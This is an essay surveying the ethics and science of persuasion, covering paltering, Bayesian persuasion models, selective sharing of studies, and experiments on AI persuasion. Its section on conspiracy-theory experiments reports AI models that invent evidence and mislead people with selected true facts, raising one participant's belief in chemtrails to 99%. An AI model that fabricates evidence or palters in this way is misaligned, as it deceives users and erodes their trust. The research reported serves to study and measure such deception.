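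The hardest case for Breakey is a listener who will misunderstand. The philosopher Stephen John has argued that scientists need not be open about how science works, because the public has an unrealistic picture of it. On his view, people who learn about normal practices, such as excluding some data sets, may start to doubt climate change for no good reason. Breakey answers that this treats people's beliefs as things to manage, and that scientists should listen to the public's concerns and address them. This seems right for a scientist who can answer questions. The engineer can do so too. If she has ten minutes, she can spend one explaining what a load test does not measure. Breakey's answer is less helpful when a warning has to fit into a single sentence.

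### AI that argued for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested how much having to be truthful limits a persuader. Earlier experiments had shown that conversations with AI could reduce belief in conspiracy theories. The new experiments also had AI argue for such theories.

Across four studies, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose ratings fell between 25 and 75. They randomly assigned each person to a written conversation with an AI model that argued for or against the theory. Most people sent four or five messages and then rated their confidence again. A separate AI model with web access checked the theories and rated 91% of them false and 2% true.

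The first three studies used OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first, the researchers used a version without its usual safeguards and allowed it to invent evidence. In the second, they gave the ordinary version the same permission. In the third, they told the ordinary version to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. The fact-checking model scored the claims the AI made for its side from 0 (false) to 100 (true), and the researchers counted claims that scored below 40 as false.

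| GPT-4o's situation | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | Accuracy of claims, for / against | False claims, for / against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, free to invent evidence | +13.6 | −12.1 | 65.0 / 77.2 | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| Ordinary version, free to invent evidence | +11.9 | −12.9 | 67.5 / 87.0 | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| Ordinary version, only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 85.6 / 89.9 | 5.9% / 4.0% |

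When the model could make things up, it was about as good at promoting the theories as at debunking them. One person began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and was 99% confident after a conversation in which the ordinary version of GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. Truth did have one advantage in the first study. Of the people who heard arguments against their theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

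People gave little sign of noticing the difference. In the first two studies, they thought the AI that promoted the theory made stronger arguments than the AI that argued against it, and they rated the two as about equally unbiased. That preference may not be reliable, because when the researchers pooled all four studies and counted only conversations in which the AI had tried to follow its instructions, people rated the AI that argued against the theory somewhat better.

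The fourth study used four models that were among the most advanced at the time, with their normal safeguards and permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | Conversations in which it tried to | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 3.6% |

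GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, so people left the conversation believing it less. The other three models promoted the theories effectively, and when told to argue against them, they lowered belief by 17 to 25 points. The share of claims that were false was more than twice as high for Gemini as for Claude, but Gemini was no more persuasive. The models differ in many other ways, but this comparison gives no reason to think that more lying makes an argument for a false theory more effective.

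### What the truth rule changed

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it about two thirds less effective at promoting the theories and barely changed how well it debunked them. This is good evidence for the view that argument favours the truth when persuaders are honest. Participants in the third study were recruited separately and were about eleven years younger on average than those in the first two, so some of the drop could be due to differences between the groups. But such differences would probably have changed the debunking results too.

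The reduction has two causes. First, GPT-4o failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to do so truthfully. It often began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points, which lowered the average. Second, the model misled people less when it did argue for the theory while mostly telling the truth, though it kept most of its effect. Belief in those conversations must have risen by roughly eight points, and Costello and colleagues report that the model kept 64% of the effect it had when it was free to invent evidence.

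The few false claims that the model still made might explain some of the remaining effect, but they can't be the main explanation, because belief also rose by about 5 points in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues think the model was paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. They distinguish an argument's local truth (whether each claim in it is true) from its global truth (whether its conclusion is true). For example, the US Army did release chemicals over American cities during the Cold War, and aircraft do seed clouds to make rain. Someone who hears only these facts may become more suspicious of the trails behind airliners, which are ordinary condensation.

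The defender can therefore say that requiring each claim to be true made a large difference and sometimes stopped the model from arguing for a falsehood at all. The critic can reply that people were still misled, and that a company could follow this rule fully while its model moved millions of users a few points towards something false. GPT-5.2 comes closer to what the defender needs, because it kept its claims accurate and usually refused to argue for the false conclusion. But a model can refuse such requests only if it can identify which conclusions are false, which is easier for the moon landing than for most political questions.

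People were also more careful about what they would say in public than about what they believed. In the fourth study, they wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the proportion who would share a supporting post fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share an opposing post rose by 22.2. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the proportion who would share a supporting post rose by only about 9 points, which could be due to chance. There was no clear change with Gemini.

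Costello and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to post doubtful claims because being wrong in public can damage their reputation. If the same holds for real posts, false beliefs would spread less easily from person to person than corrections do. But this hesitation would not help much against a persuader that talks to everyone directly, and people can vote based on a belief they would be embarrassed to post.

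### Whether selected truths are still rational argument

Many palters count as rational persuasion in the thin sense, as the engineer's selected findings do. A palter usually works because the true statement is some evidence for the false conclusion. A car that starts in freezing weather is a bit more likely to be reliable, and a buyer who has only ever built housing is more likely to build housing again. The listener is right to take these facts into account, but she doesn't know that the speaker has much better evidence against the conclusion.

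So the same act can be both rational persuasion and deception, and then it makes little sense to ask which is worse. A defender who wants to keep the two separate needs a rule about what persuaders leave out as well as what they say. The standard of honest selection provides one: a persuader leaves out nothing she expects would change her listeners' minds. The palterer and Breakey's Anna both violate this standard, although Anna's conclusion may be true. A model that followed it would have had to explain condensation if it mentioned the Army's tests, and few people would have become more suspicious after hearing both.

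This standard is much harder to enforce. A fact-checker can look up each claim in a speech, but there is no list of everything the speaker might have said, and people who disagree about the conclusion will often disagree about what was worth mentioning. Costello and colleagues suspect that paltering may be especially hard to detect and counter for this reason. Fact-checking the engineer's remarks about rust, for example, would find nothing false.

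Corrections did work well in their experiments. After the AI argued for a theory, the researchers warned people that it might have used false information, and a model then rebutted its false claims in a second conversation. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started, and the person who had become 99% confident about the chemicals dropped to 10%. But most people who hear a misleading argument never get a correction like this one, which came immediately, from a model that could read the whole earlier conversation and the instructions the AI had been given.

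It also suits lies better than selected truths. Someone who wants to correct the invented crack has to show the town that the beam is sound, and the engineer's argument then loses its main premise. Correcting the selected findings requires someone to know about the load test, explain what it means, and convince people that it matters more than the rust, which is still there. But the town would not have to unlearn anything, and an engineer who avoids outright lies might admit to the test if asked.

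Correction can also lead people to the wrong conclusion when the persuader was right. If the town votes for the new bridge and then learns that she hid the load test, people may decide that the old bridge was fine and cancel the work. She could explain why the test is such weak evidence of how the beams will hold up, but by then people would have good reason not to trust her.

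## What truthful evidence can do to a perfectly rational listener

The people who grew more confident in conspiracy theories after hearing mostly true claims were ordinary adults, and a more careful listener might have asked what the AI had left out. Economists have studied the most careful listener possible, a Bayesian who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability and knows what the persuader wants and how he chooses what to tell her. No real person is like this. But if truthful evidence can do harm even when she is listening, careless listening can't be the whole explanation of the harm.

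A perfectly rational listener uses Bayes' rule to work out how far new evidence should change her beliefs. Suppose 10 of every 100 bridges of a certain age have a hidden fault. A scan raises an alarm at 9 of those 10, but also at 18 of the 90 sound ones. If it raises an alarm at the town's bridge, the chance of a fault goes up from one in ten to one in three, because 9 of the 27 bridges with alarms are faulty. Someone who forgot about the false alarms might think the chance was nine in ten.

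### Thirty guilty defendants and sixty convictions

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, ask whether a persuader who must tell the truth can gain anything from a perfectly rational listener. Their example is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge thinks wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals are equally bad, so she convicts whenever the probability of guilt is at least one half. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the experts. The law requires him to report the full results, and the judge knows what he chose to investigate and why.

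If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone, because any given defendant is probably innocent. If he finds out the whole truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. He gets the most convictions from an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A flagged defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

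| What the judge learns | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The result of the prosecutor's investigation | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| The whole truth | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The judge makes 30 mistakes whether or not the prosecutor investigates. By her own measure she is no better or worse off, and only the prosecutor gains.

Evidence can raise a Bayesian listener's belief in some cases only if it lowers it in others, so the judge's average belief in guilt, over all 100 defendants, has to stay at 30%. Without an investigation, she thinks each defendant is 30% likely to be guilty and acquits them all. The prosecutor's investigation lowers that probability to 0% for 40 defendants and raises it to 50%, just enough for her to convict, for the other 60. The average is still 30%. He loses no convictions by clearing the 40, because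 she would have acquitted them anyway, and clearing them is what allows her belief about the other 60 to rise. Kamenica and Gentzkow think a good car salesman does something similar when he frankly tells some customers that a car isn't for them, which makes the rest more willing to believe him.

A single Bayesian listener can never expect to lose by hearing evidence, since she could always ignore it. But this guarantee doesn't extend to the people her decision affects. The 30 innocent people the judge convicts are much worse off than if the prosecutor had presented no evidence. The judge also does far worse than she would with the whole truth.

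A stricter standard of proof would help them all. If the judge convicted only when she was at least 90% sure of guilt, the prosecutor's best investigation would flag the 30 guilty defendants and about 3 innocent ones, and the judge would be right about 97% of the time. Even a judge who minds wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally does better if she can commit in advance to demanding more evidence than she strictly needs.

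It is hard to find a deception here. The prosecutor passes the test of openness that liars fail, because he could announce his aim and method in open court, and in the example he more or less does. He avoids finding out too much, but he holds back nothing he knows.

### Why lying gets the prosecutor nothing

Suppose instead that the prosecutor has no evidence to show and can only say whether each defendant is guilty. He would say "guilty" every time. The judge knows this, so she would learn nothing and acquit all 100. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, proves more generally that if a persuader cares only about getting the listener to do what he wants, and can say anything without penalty, nothing he says will sway a Bayesian listener in his favour. If some message did sway her, he would always send it, so she would have no reason to heed it.

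Truthful evidence therefore works better than lying against this listener. The prosecutor gets 60 convictions by investigating and reporting honestly, and none by lying. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other way of communicating, with or without lies, would get him more convictions.

This reverses the usual ranking of dangers, but only because nobody can fool the judge about the prosecutor's aims. Most liars rely on listeners who think the speaker may well be honest. The sellers in the land negotiation thought this of the buyer who told them he would build housing. A Bayesian listener can also believe a bare assertion if she and the speaker want similar things. In Little's simplest version, she can take the speaker at his word if he cares about her making the right decision at least as much as about getting his way. For this reason, a patient may be able to rely on a doctor's word but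 would ask a salesman for proof.

Little also describes the prosecutor's strategy in terms of lying, which makes the difference between evidence and lies look small. In this version, the prosecutor says "guilty" of every guilty defendant and, by a fixed rule that the judge knows, of 3 in 7 innocent ones. He lies about 30 of every 100 defendants, but the judge does the same calculation as before and reaches the same verdicts. A Bayesian listener responds to how closely a message correlates with the facts, whether or not the speaker believes it. Lies harm the rest of us largely because we don't know how often people tell them.

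### What the prosecutor has to promise

The result depends above all on commitment. The prosecutor must choose an investigation, let the judge see what it is, and report the findings even when they hurt his case. If he could report whatever he liked, he would flag everyone, and the judge would learn nothing from a flag.

Kamenica and Gentzkow think the assumption that persuaders can't hide their results is a fair approximation in some settings. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court ruled that a prosecutor violates due process by failing to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals will consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone. A soft drink company that holds a public taste test can't hide the result.

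The promise does not have to be perfect. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies official reports that are honest only some of the time. A leader dictates the rest, and the audience can't tell which kind it is reading. Suppose the judge thinks the prosecutor reports honestly in 80% of cases and says "flagged" in the other 20%, whatever the test finds. The prosecutor can make up for this by running a better test, one that flags only 2 in 7 of the innocent, and still get 60 convictions. Better tests can keep compensating as long as at least 4 in 7 of his reports are honest. Below that share, even a perfect test would not make his flags believable, and convictions fall from 60 to none.

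The prosecutor also needs to know what the judge believes at the start. If he designs his investigation for a judge who starts at 30% and she starts at 29%, a flag takes her only to about 49%, and she acquits everyone. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) studies an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know the judge's starting belief. A cautious prosecutor would leave some margin for error by flagging fewer innocent people.

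The judge's choice must also be all or nothing. If she set fines in proportion to the probability of guilt, the investigation would raise some fines and lower others but leave the average unchanged. Little thinks theorists often overlook this condition. He also doubts that commitment explains much political persuasion, since a campaign desperate to win can hardly promise not to exaggerate. He finds commitment more plausible for a newspaper or a state broadcaster, whose owners set a general policy on slant and leave individual stories to others.

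Still, people in a laboratory behave much as the theory predicts when the rules enforce the promise. Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion* found that lone persuaders chose noisy investigations and that listeners followed what the results suggested.

The same evidence can push two Bayesian listeners further apart if they disagree about something in the background, such as whom to trust. *Change My View*, by Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, explains this effect with the example of the US Senate hearing of September 2018 at which Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh testified. Before the hearing, 42% of Americans were unsure which of them to believe. Afterwards only 22% were, while 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. The polls don't measure whether viewers reasoned well, but it is mathematically possible that many of them did and that hearing the evidence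 still divided them.

### Voters who all lose by hearing the truth

Evidence is guaranteed never to hurt a single listener, because she can ignore any that would harm her. This guarantee doesn't extend to voters, because a voter can't make her neighbours ignore the evidence. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives an example in which a politician makes all three voters worse off by publishing true and relevant information.

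Suppose the engineer's town has three districts, with one vote each, that decide by majority whether to build a bridge that will benefit only one of them. Ground conditions will determine which one, and at the start each district is equally likely to benefit. If the bridge is built, that district gains 1.1 and each of the others loses 1. With no further information, every district expects to lose 0.3 on average, so all three vote no. If they knew where the bridge would go, the two losing districts would vote no, and the proposal would still fail.

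The mayor wants the bridge, so he commissions a survey that shows only one district where it can't go. Suppose it rules out the third district. The first and second now each have an even chance of getting the bridge, so each expects to gain 0.05 on average if it is built, and they outvote the third. Whichever district the survey rules out, the other two vote the same way, so the town always builds the bridge. Before the survey comes out, every district can therefore expect to be 0.3 worse off than if nobody had commissioned it.

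No one in this example is mistaken. The survey is accurate, the voters know why the mayor designed it as he did, and each votes in their own interest. The 1,001 voters who followed a single adviser, by contrast, went wrong only when she was mistaken. The three districts would agree in advance not to read the report if they could, but once it is released, two of them have a reason to break the agreement.

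Alonso and Câmara prove that, under simple majority rule, a politician who controls the evidence and only wants the proposal to pass never leaves a majority of voters better off than if they had voted on what they already knew. The politician may leave a majority worse off, even if all the voters would agree with one another once they knew the facts.

Requiring unanimity prevents this, because the politician then has to convince everyone at once, and no voter can end up worse off on average than with no evidence. It has much the same effect as the judge's stricter standard of proof. In the town, the district that the survey ruled out would veto the bridge. But unanimity also blocks some proposals that most people have good reason to want, so few towns would adopt it for everything. Alonso and Câmara assume that voters can't run their own investigations, and letting them do so may be the cheaper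 remedy. If the district that has lost its chance pays for a second survey to find out which of the other two will get the bridge, the majority for the bridge disappears.

### Real studies that somebody else has picked

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) presents a computer model of selectively sharing studies, a method the American tobacco industry used. In 1954 an industry committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that stressed research favourable to smoking, much of it by independent scientists, and questioned the rest. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway have argued that the strategy worked. But many doctors and legislators smoked, and the companies also gave money to politicians, so it is hard to say how much difference such pamphlets made. A model can isolate the effect of the selective sharing.

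In the model, scientists compare an old treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often, perhaps 55% of the time. They test the new treatment in small studies, share the results with colleagues and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policy makers run no studies. They start out sceptical of the new treatment, hear results from some of the scientists and update in the same way. A propagandist looks through all the scientists' studies and sends the policy makers only those in which the new treatment did badly. These studies are real and properly done. Yet under many conditions the policy makers become almost certain that the old treatment is better, even as the scientists become almost certain, correctly, that the new one is.

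The propagandist relies on real results that are misleading by chance. If a treatment works 55% of the time, it will work for fewer than half of the patients in about 26% of ten-patient studies, but in fewer than one in a thousand studies with a thousand patients. The propagandist therefore does best when studies are small, the real difference is slight, and policy makers listen to few scientists. Adding more scientists doesn't necessarily help policy makers. If a policy maker still hears from only five of them, the others mainly give the propagandist more results to choose from.

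Weatherall and colleagues conclude that fraud is often unnecessary, and that it is riskier than sharing real results and can be less effective. They also model a journalist who reports one study on each side in every round, much as American rules required of broadcasters between 1949 and 1987. The audience still reaches the truth, but much more slowly than if the journalist picked studies at random.

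The policy makers apply Bayes' rule correctly to each study, but unlike the judge, they treat the propagandist's selection as a fair sample. Suppose there are 100 studies of ten patients each, and he shares only the 26 in which the new treatment did badly. A policy maker who sees only those will conclude that the new treatment is worse than the old one. Someone who knows that there were 100 studies, and that he shares every bad result, can reason that a treatment that worked only 45% of the time would have produced about 50 bad results. She will therefore take the 26 as overwhelming evidence that the new treatment is better.

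So selective sharing can't systematically fool a listener who knows how the persuader selects. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policy makers might learn to correct for it, though they also mention evidence that some sensible-looking corrections leave people permanently divided. To make the correction, the listener also needs to know how many studies there were, which she is unlikely to learn from a pamphlet.

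Kamenica and Gentzkow reach a similar view of industry research, but they start from a fully rational listener. In their example, a lobbyist trying to influence a rational politician commissions either a study that reveals everything or no study, depending on how far the two share the same aims. Because real industries often fund studies that tend to favor them, Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the intended audience may be less than fully rational. They allow that lobbyists may instead be distorting the results or have more complicated aims than the example assumes.

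### When the persuader supplies only an interpretation

A persuader can also tell people how to interpret the evidence without changing it. In an example from *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021), an investor is deciding whether to back an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. She starts with no idea how good he is. If his chance of success has always been the same, which is true in the example, she should give his next company a 57% chance. He tells her that he changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. If she accepts this, she should raise her estimate to 80%.

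His story also fits the record better. If nothing changed, two failures followed by three successes had a probability of 1.7%. If he changed as a businessman after the second failure, the probability was 8.3%. An investor who goes with the explanation that makes the facts most probable will believe him, even if an honest friend has already told her the truth. The engineer could do the same with rust measurements that the whole town has seen, by saying that only the ones taken since the last flood matter.

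Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that people are most easily persuaded of a wrong story when the data are very random, as in financial markets, because the true story then fits any particular record badly. More data can even help the persuader, since a longer history has more points at which he can claim that things changed. But his influence is limited, because a story that makes the facts look unsurprising also gives people little reason to change their minds. For example, no one can convince you that a boy who makes one free throw is the next great basketball player, because so many boys make free throws.

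Schwartzstein and Sunderam make clear that the investor is not a Bayesian listener. She has no prior opinion about how likely each story is, and she doesn't allow for the entrepreneur having chosen his after seeing the record. If she had started out 90% sure that nothing would change, and had split the other 10% equally among the four points at which something might have, Bayes' rule would have raised her forecast from 57% to only about 61%. She would be protected by having thought of the other stories herself. Aina shows in *Tailored Stories* that a persuader can influence a listener who lacks this protection even before either of them knows what the evidence will be, by offering her ways to interpret whatever turns up.

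### Reading silence as bad news

A listener who knows that the persuader is hiding something can use that knowledge against him. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied persuaders who can keep quiet but can't lie, because the listener can check whatever they say. As Little explains, in the simplest case such a persuader ends up revealing everything.

Suppose the engineer has run a load test and scored it from 0, for a bridge in perfect condition, to 1, for a bridge about to fall down. Every score is equally likely, and she wants the town to think the score is high. She might plan to publish only scores above 0.5. Silence would then mean a score between 0 and 0.5, and the town would assume 0.25, so an engineer with a score of 0.4 would do better to publish it. If she instead published everything above 0.25, the town would take silence to mean about 0.125, and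 an engineer with a score of 0.2 would do better to publish too. The same reasoning repeats until silence means a score of 0, so hiding the test would persuade the town that the bridge was in perfect condition.

This is a strong defence against paltering, but it works only if the town knows she ran the test. If the town thinks there is only an even chance she did, her silence could be innocent, and she can safely hide any score below about 0.41. The town also has to be able to check what she publishes and draw the right conclusion when she publishes nothing. Little cites experiments suggesting that people find this last step difficult.

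Even perfect suspicion cannot protect a town from an engineer who never runs the test. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their prosecutor gets the same 60 convictions if the law lets him hide results but not fake them, as long as the judge knows which investigation he carried out. He doesn't need to hide anything because he chose an investigation that wouldn't produce results he'd want to hide. Tobacco companies can likewise limit how precise their research is before it starts. A duty to disclose results doesn't prevent this, so a town that wants to know about the beams has to order the load test itself.

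### Persuaders who want opposite things

Competition can reveal some of what a lone persuader would choose not to find out. Suppose the defendants have a lawyer who wants as many acquittals as possible and can order any test the prosecutor can. The lawyer gains by investigating further whenever the judge is about to convict someone who might be innocent, and the prosecutor gains by it whenever the judge is about to acquit someone who might be guilty. One of them therefore always has a reason to continue until the truth is out, and the judge then convicts the 30 guilty defendants and nobody else.

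Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, study the general case, in which any number of persuaders can run whatever investigations they like and can withhold results but not falsify them. They find that more competition tends to reveal more information. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) lists other work with similar findings, including a 2023 result that persuaders with opposed aims can disclose everything.

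How much rival persuaders reveal depends a good deal on what they want. A second prosecutor adds nothing, because he is just as happy as the first with 60 convictions. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), firms competing for the same customer each decide how much to reveal about their own product. Each firm reveals more as the number of firms grows, but they reveal everything only in the limit, as that number goes to infinity. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) describes a different setting in which two persuaders are enough to reveal everything.

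The rivals also need access to the evidence. Gentzkow and Kamenica found in a second 2017 article that the effect of competition depends on which investigations each persuader can run. If the defence lawyer can't afford a forensic laboratory, the prosecutor again controls the evidence. When Wu and Ye had two persuaders with competing aims investigate in turn, the pair revealed more than a lone persuader had, though not everything, and the first of them relied less on noisy tests.

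Competition among persuaders helps less when they are offering interpretations of facts that everyone already has. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that each persuader must then tell a story that fits the facts at least as well as his rivals' stories. The winning stories fit so well that the facts seem unsurprising, so listeners stay close to what they believed at the start. Even a persuader who wants people to believe the truth may have to defend it with a false story that fits better than the true one.

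## Whether listeners can test the arguments they are given

A perfectly rational listener who knows how a persuader selects his evidence can allow for that selection. Nobody at the town meeting reasons like that, and the defence of rational argument doesn't require them to, but it does depend on their being able to examine the engineer's reasons and reject the bad ones.

But a listener may be free to reject an argument and still have no good way to decide whether she should. Even if the speaker doesn't lie, the listener may hear more claims than she can check, find the subject too technical, or trust the speaker too much to try.

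### More claims than anyone can check

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults talk about politics with one of 19 language models. They told the models to argue for one of 707 positions, balanced between left and right. They then compared people's opinions afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 100, with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a typical version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points. In the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

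Tailoring the message to each person made AI only about 0.4 points more persuasive, though many people had expected AI to persuade this way. The researchers estimated that scaling up a model to use ten times as much computing power in its initial training would add 1.6 points. The largest gains came from post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves, and from telling the model how to argue. Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%.

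The researchers tried eight instructions, including ones to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, and use the canvassing method that Marshall finds manipulative. The most effective instruction, to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The moral appeals and the canvassing method did worse than the bare instruction.

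The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate:

| What the researchers changed | Persuasive effect, in points | Share of claims that were accurate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Told the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 (GPT-4o and GPT-4.5) |
| Used a newer GPT-4o in place of an older one of about the same size | +3.5 | −12.5 |
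| Had a second model pick the most persuasive of a dozen or more possible replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Trained the model to imitate successful conversations (open models) | +0.3, which could be chance | +4.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues think much of the persuasion came from claim density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. When they told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Claim density statistically explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions they tested.

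However, the researchers varied the models' instructions and training, not the number of claims directly, so fact-heavy conversations may have persuaded people partly for other reasons. For example, picking the most persuasive reply added only about 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points each, those claims would account for about a third of a point of the 2.3-point gain.

A fact-checking model rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But the researchers estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, so a listener would hear about seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation in the study.

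The inaccuracy doesn't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, by AISI, the British government institute whose researchers led the study, suggests that a model that has to produce many facts may run out of reliable ones.

This is partly good news for defenders of argument, since people responded better to evidence than to the other methods. But the number of facts offered for a position is a poor guide to whether it is right, even if all of them are true. The researchers chose which position each model would defend, and a model that can find 25 facts in favour of a policy can often find 25 against it. A listener who hears only the first 25 mostly learns that the model is good at finding facts. To correct for this, the listener would need to know what the other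 side could have produced, just as the policy makers who read only the propagandist's studies needed to know how many he had left out.

AI also seems to out-persuade experts largely because it can supply a lot of information quickly (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*). An engineer who wants the town to be able to test her argument could instead publish the whole report, name the three or four findings her conclusion depends on, and say who else could check them.

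### Arguments too hard to judge

A listener with only a few claims to consider may still be unable to weigh them. Marin (2024), in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, imagines someone who looks online for a healthier diet and finds two camps, one recommending a high-fat diet and the other a high-carbohydrate one. They disagree about whether LDL cholesterol or the ratio of triglycerides to HDL is the better guide to health, and each can cite real studies. A reader with no medical training can't tell which studies matter more, so her choice may depend on which camp she heard first, and that choice could affect her health for decades.

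Marin accepts Mitchell and Douglas's conclusion that rational persuasion can be wrongful, but attributes most of the wrong to the setting rather than the reasons. Social media encourages people to rely on their own reasoning about subjects that require special knowledge, in this case statistics and epidemiology, and does little to help them acquire that knowledge. She thinks people who form opinions there form them in the wrong way, even when the opinions are true. Marin would also add to Mitchell and Douglas's question, whether the persuader has the standing to persuade, the question of whether the listener has the standing to decide by her own reasoning. She thinks the reader in the diet case lacks that standing, and should leave the dispute about blood tests alone and eat what her doctor recommends.

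The setting is only part of the problem, because the same reader would be no better able to judge the two sets of studies if she found them in a university library. A better setting would help mainly by directing her to someone who can judge them. A persuader who knows his readers can't judge the studies and counts on that deserves some of the blame wherever he publishes.

Scott Alexander, who called debate an asymmetric weapon, defends a more drastic response in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay first published in 2013. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, whose *Ages in Chaos* rewrites ancient history, and thought it was obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on. He stopped going back and forth after reading other eccentric historians, who each seemed to have overwhelming evidence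 but contradicted one another. For example, one traced the Noah's Flood story to the sinking of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. Since some of the arguments that had convinced him must be wrong, he decided that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and would believe the professors.

Alexander points out that Bayes' rule supports him. If false arguments convince a listener as often as true ones, her finding an argument convincing is no evidence that it is true. Suppose she gives a strange theory a one in ten chance of being true. If the case for it would convince her 90% of the time whether or not the theory was true, she should stay at one in ten. If a true theory would convince her 90% of the time and a false one 60% of the time, she should go up only to one in seven.

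He ignores arguments this way only in a few fields where he knows little and deceptive arguments are notorious. But he thinks most people are right to do it much more often, because politicians and swindlers could otherwise talk them into anything. He admits that people who reject whatever sounds weird will also reject some truths, such as the claim that astrology doesn't work, which sounds weird in some circles. He is glad that a few people do take strange arguments seriously, since only they can find out that something everyone believes is wrong.

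This is a problem for the argument that listeners stay in control by weighing reasons, because Alexander's listener stays in control by refusing to weigh them. Her refusal protects her from a clever fraud, but it also prevents an honest engineer from convincing her of a surprising and correct report. She also needs a good authority to fall back on. Alexander can probably rely on the professors of archaeology, but someone who trusts the wrong authorities would be stuck with those authorities' mistakes.

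Moral and philosophical arguments are harder still to test. Engineers can see whether a bridge holds, and mathematicians can check a proof line by line, but no similar test can show whether people who will live in a thousand years matter as much as people alive today. So an honest, well-meaning and extremely persuasive AI could convince most of the world of a mistaken moral principle, and later events might never reveal the mistake.

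The obvious way to train a model in philosophy is to have philosophers grade its arguments and reward it for good grades. The model would then learn to write arguments that philosophers find convincing, whether or not they are correct. Its developers might also use questions with known answers and penalise the model whenever it persuaded people of a wrong one. They would then have to hope that it also became less persuasive when it was wrong about ethics, which is far from certain.

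This worry assumes that moral questions have right answers, which some philosophers deny. Philosophers have some ways to test a principle, such as looking for contradictions or for cases in which following it would be appalling. But finding those cases can take many years and can require people who dislike the principle. If a model persuaded nearly everyone at once, few people might still be looking for them.

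### Trusting the speaker, and not bothering to argue

Marin and Alexander both end up recommending trust, in a doctor or in professors. This is usually sensible, but people who trust a speaker may stop testing what the speaker tells them. The psychologists Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman showed this in an experiment published in 1981. Students heard either strong or weak arguments for requiring everyone to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Some believed the arguments came from a commission led by a Princeton professor, and others from a high school class.

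When the students thought the university might introduce the exam the next year, the quality of the arguments influenced them most. When they thought it would come in ten years, long after they had left, the source mattered more. So people seem to scrutinise arguments most when they have something to lose. This is more reassuring about diets than about politics, because one voter among thousands has little chance of changing the result and so has little reason to study the engineer's figures.

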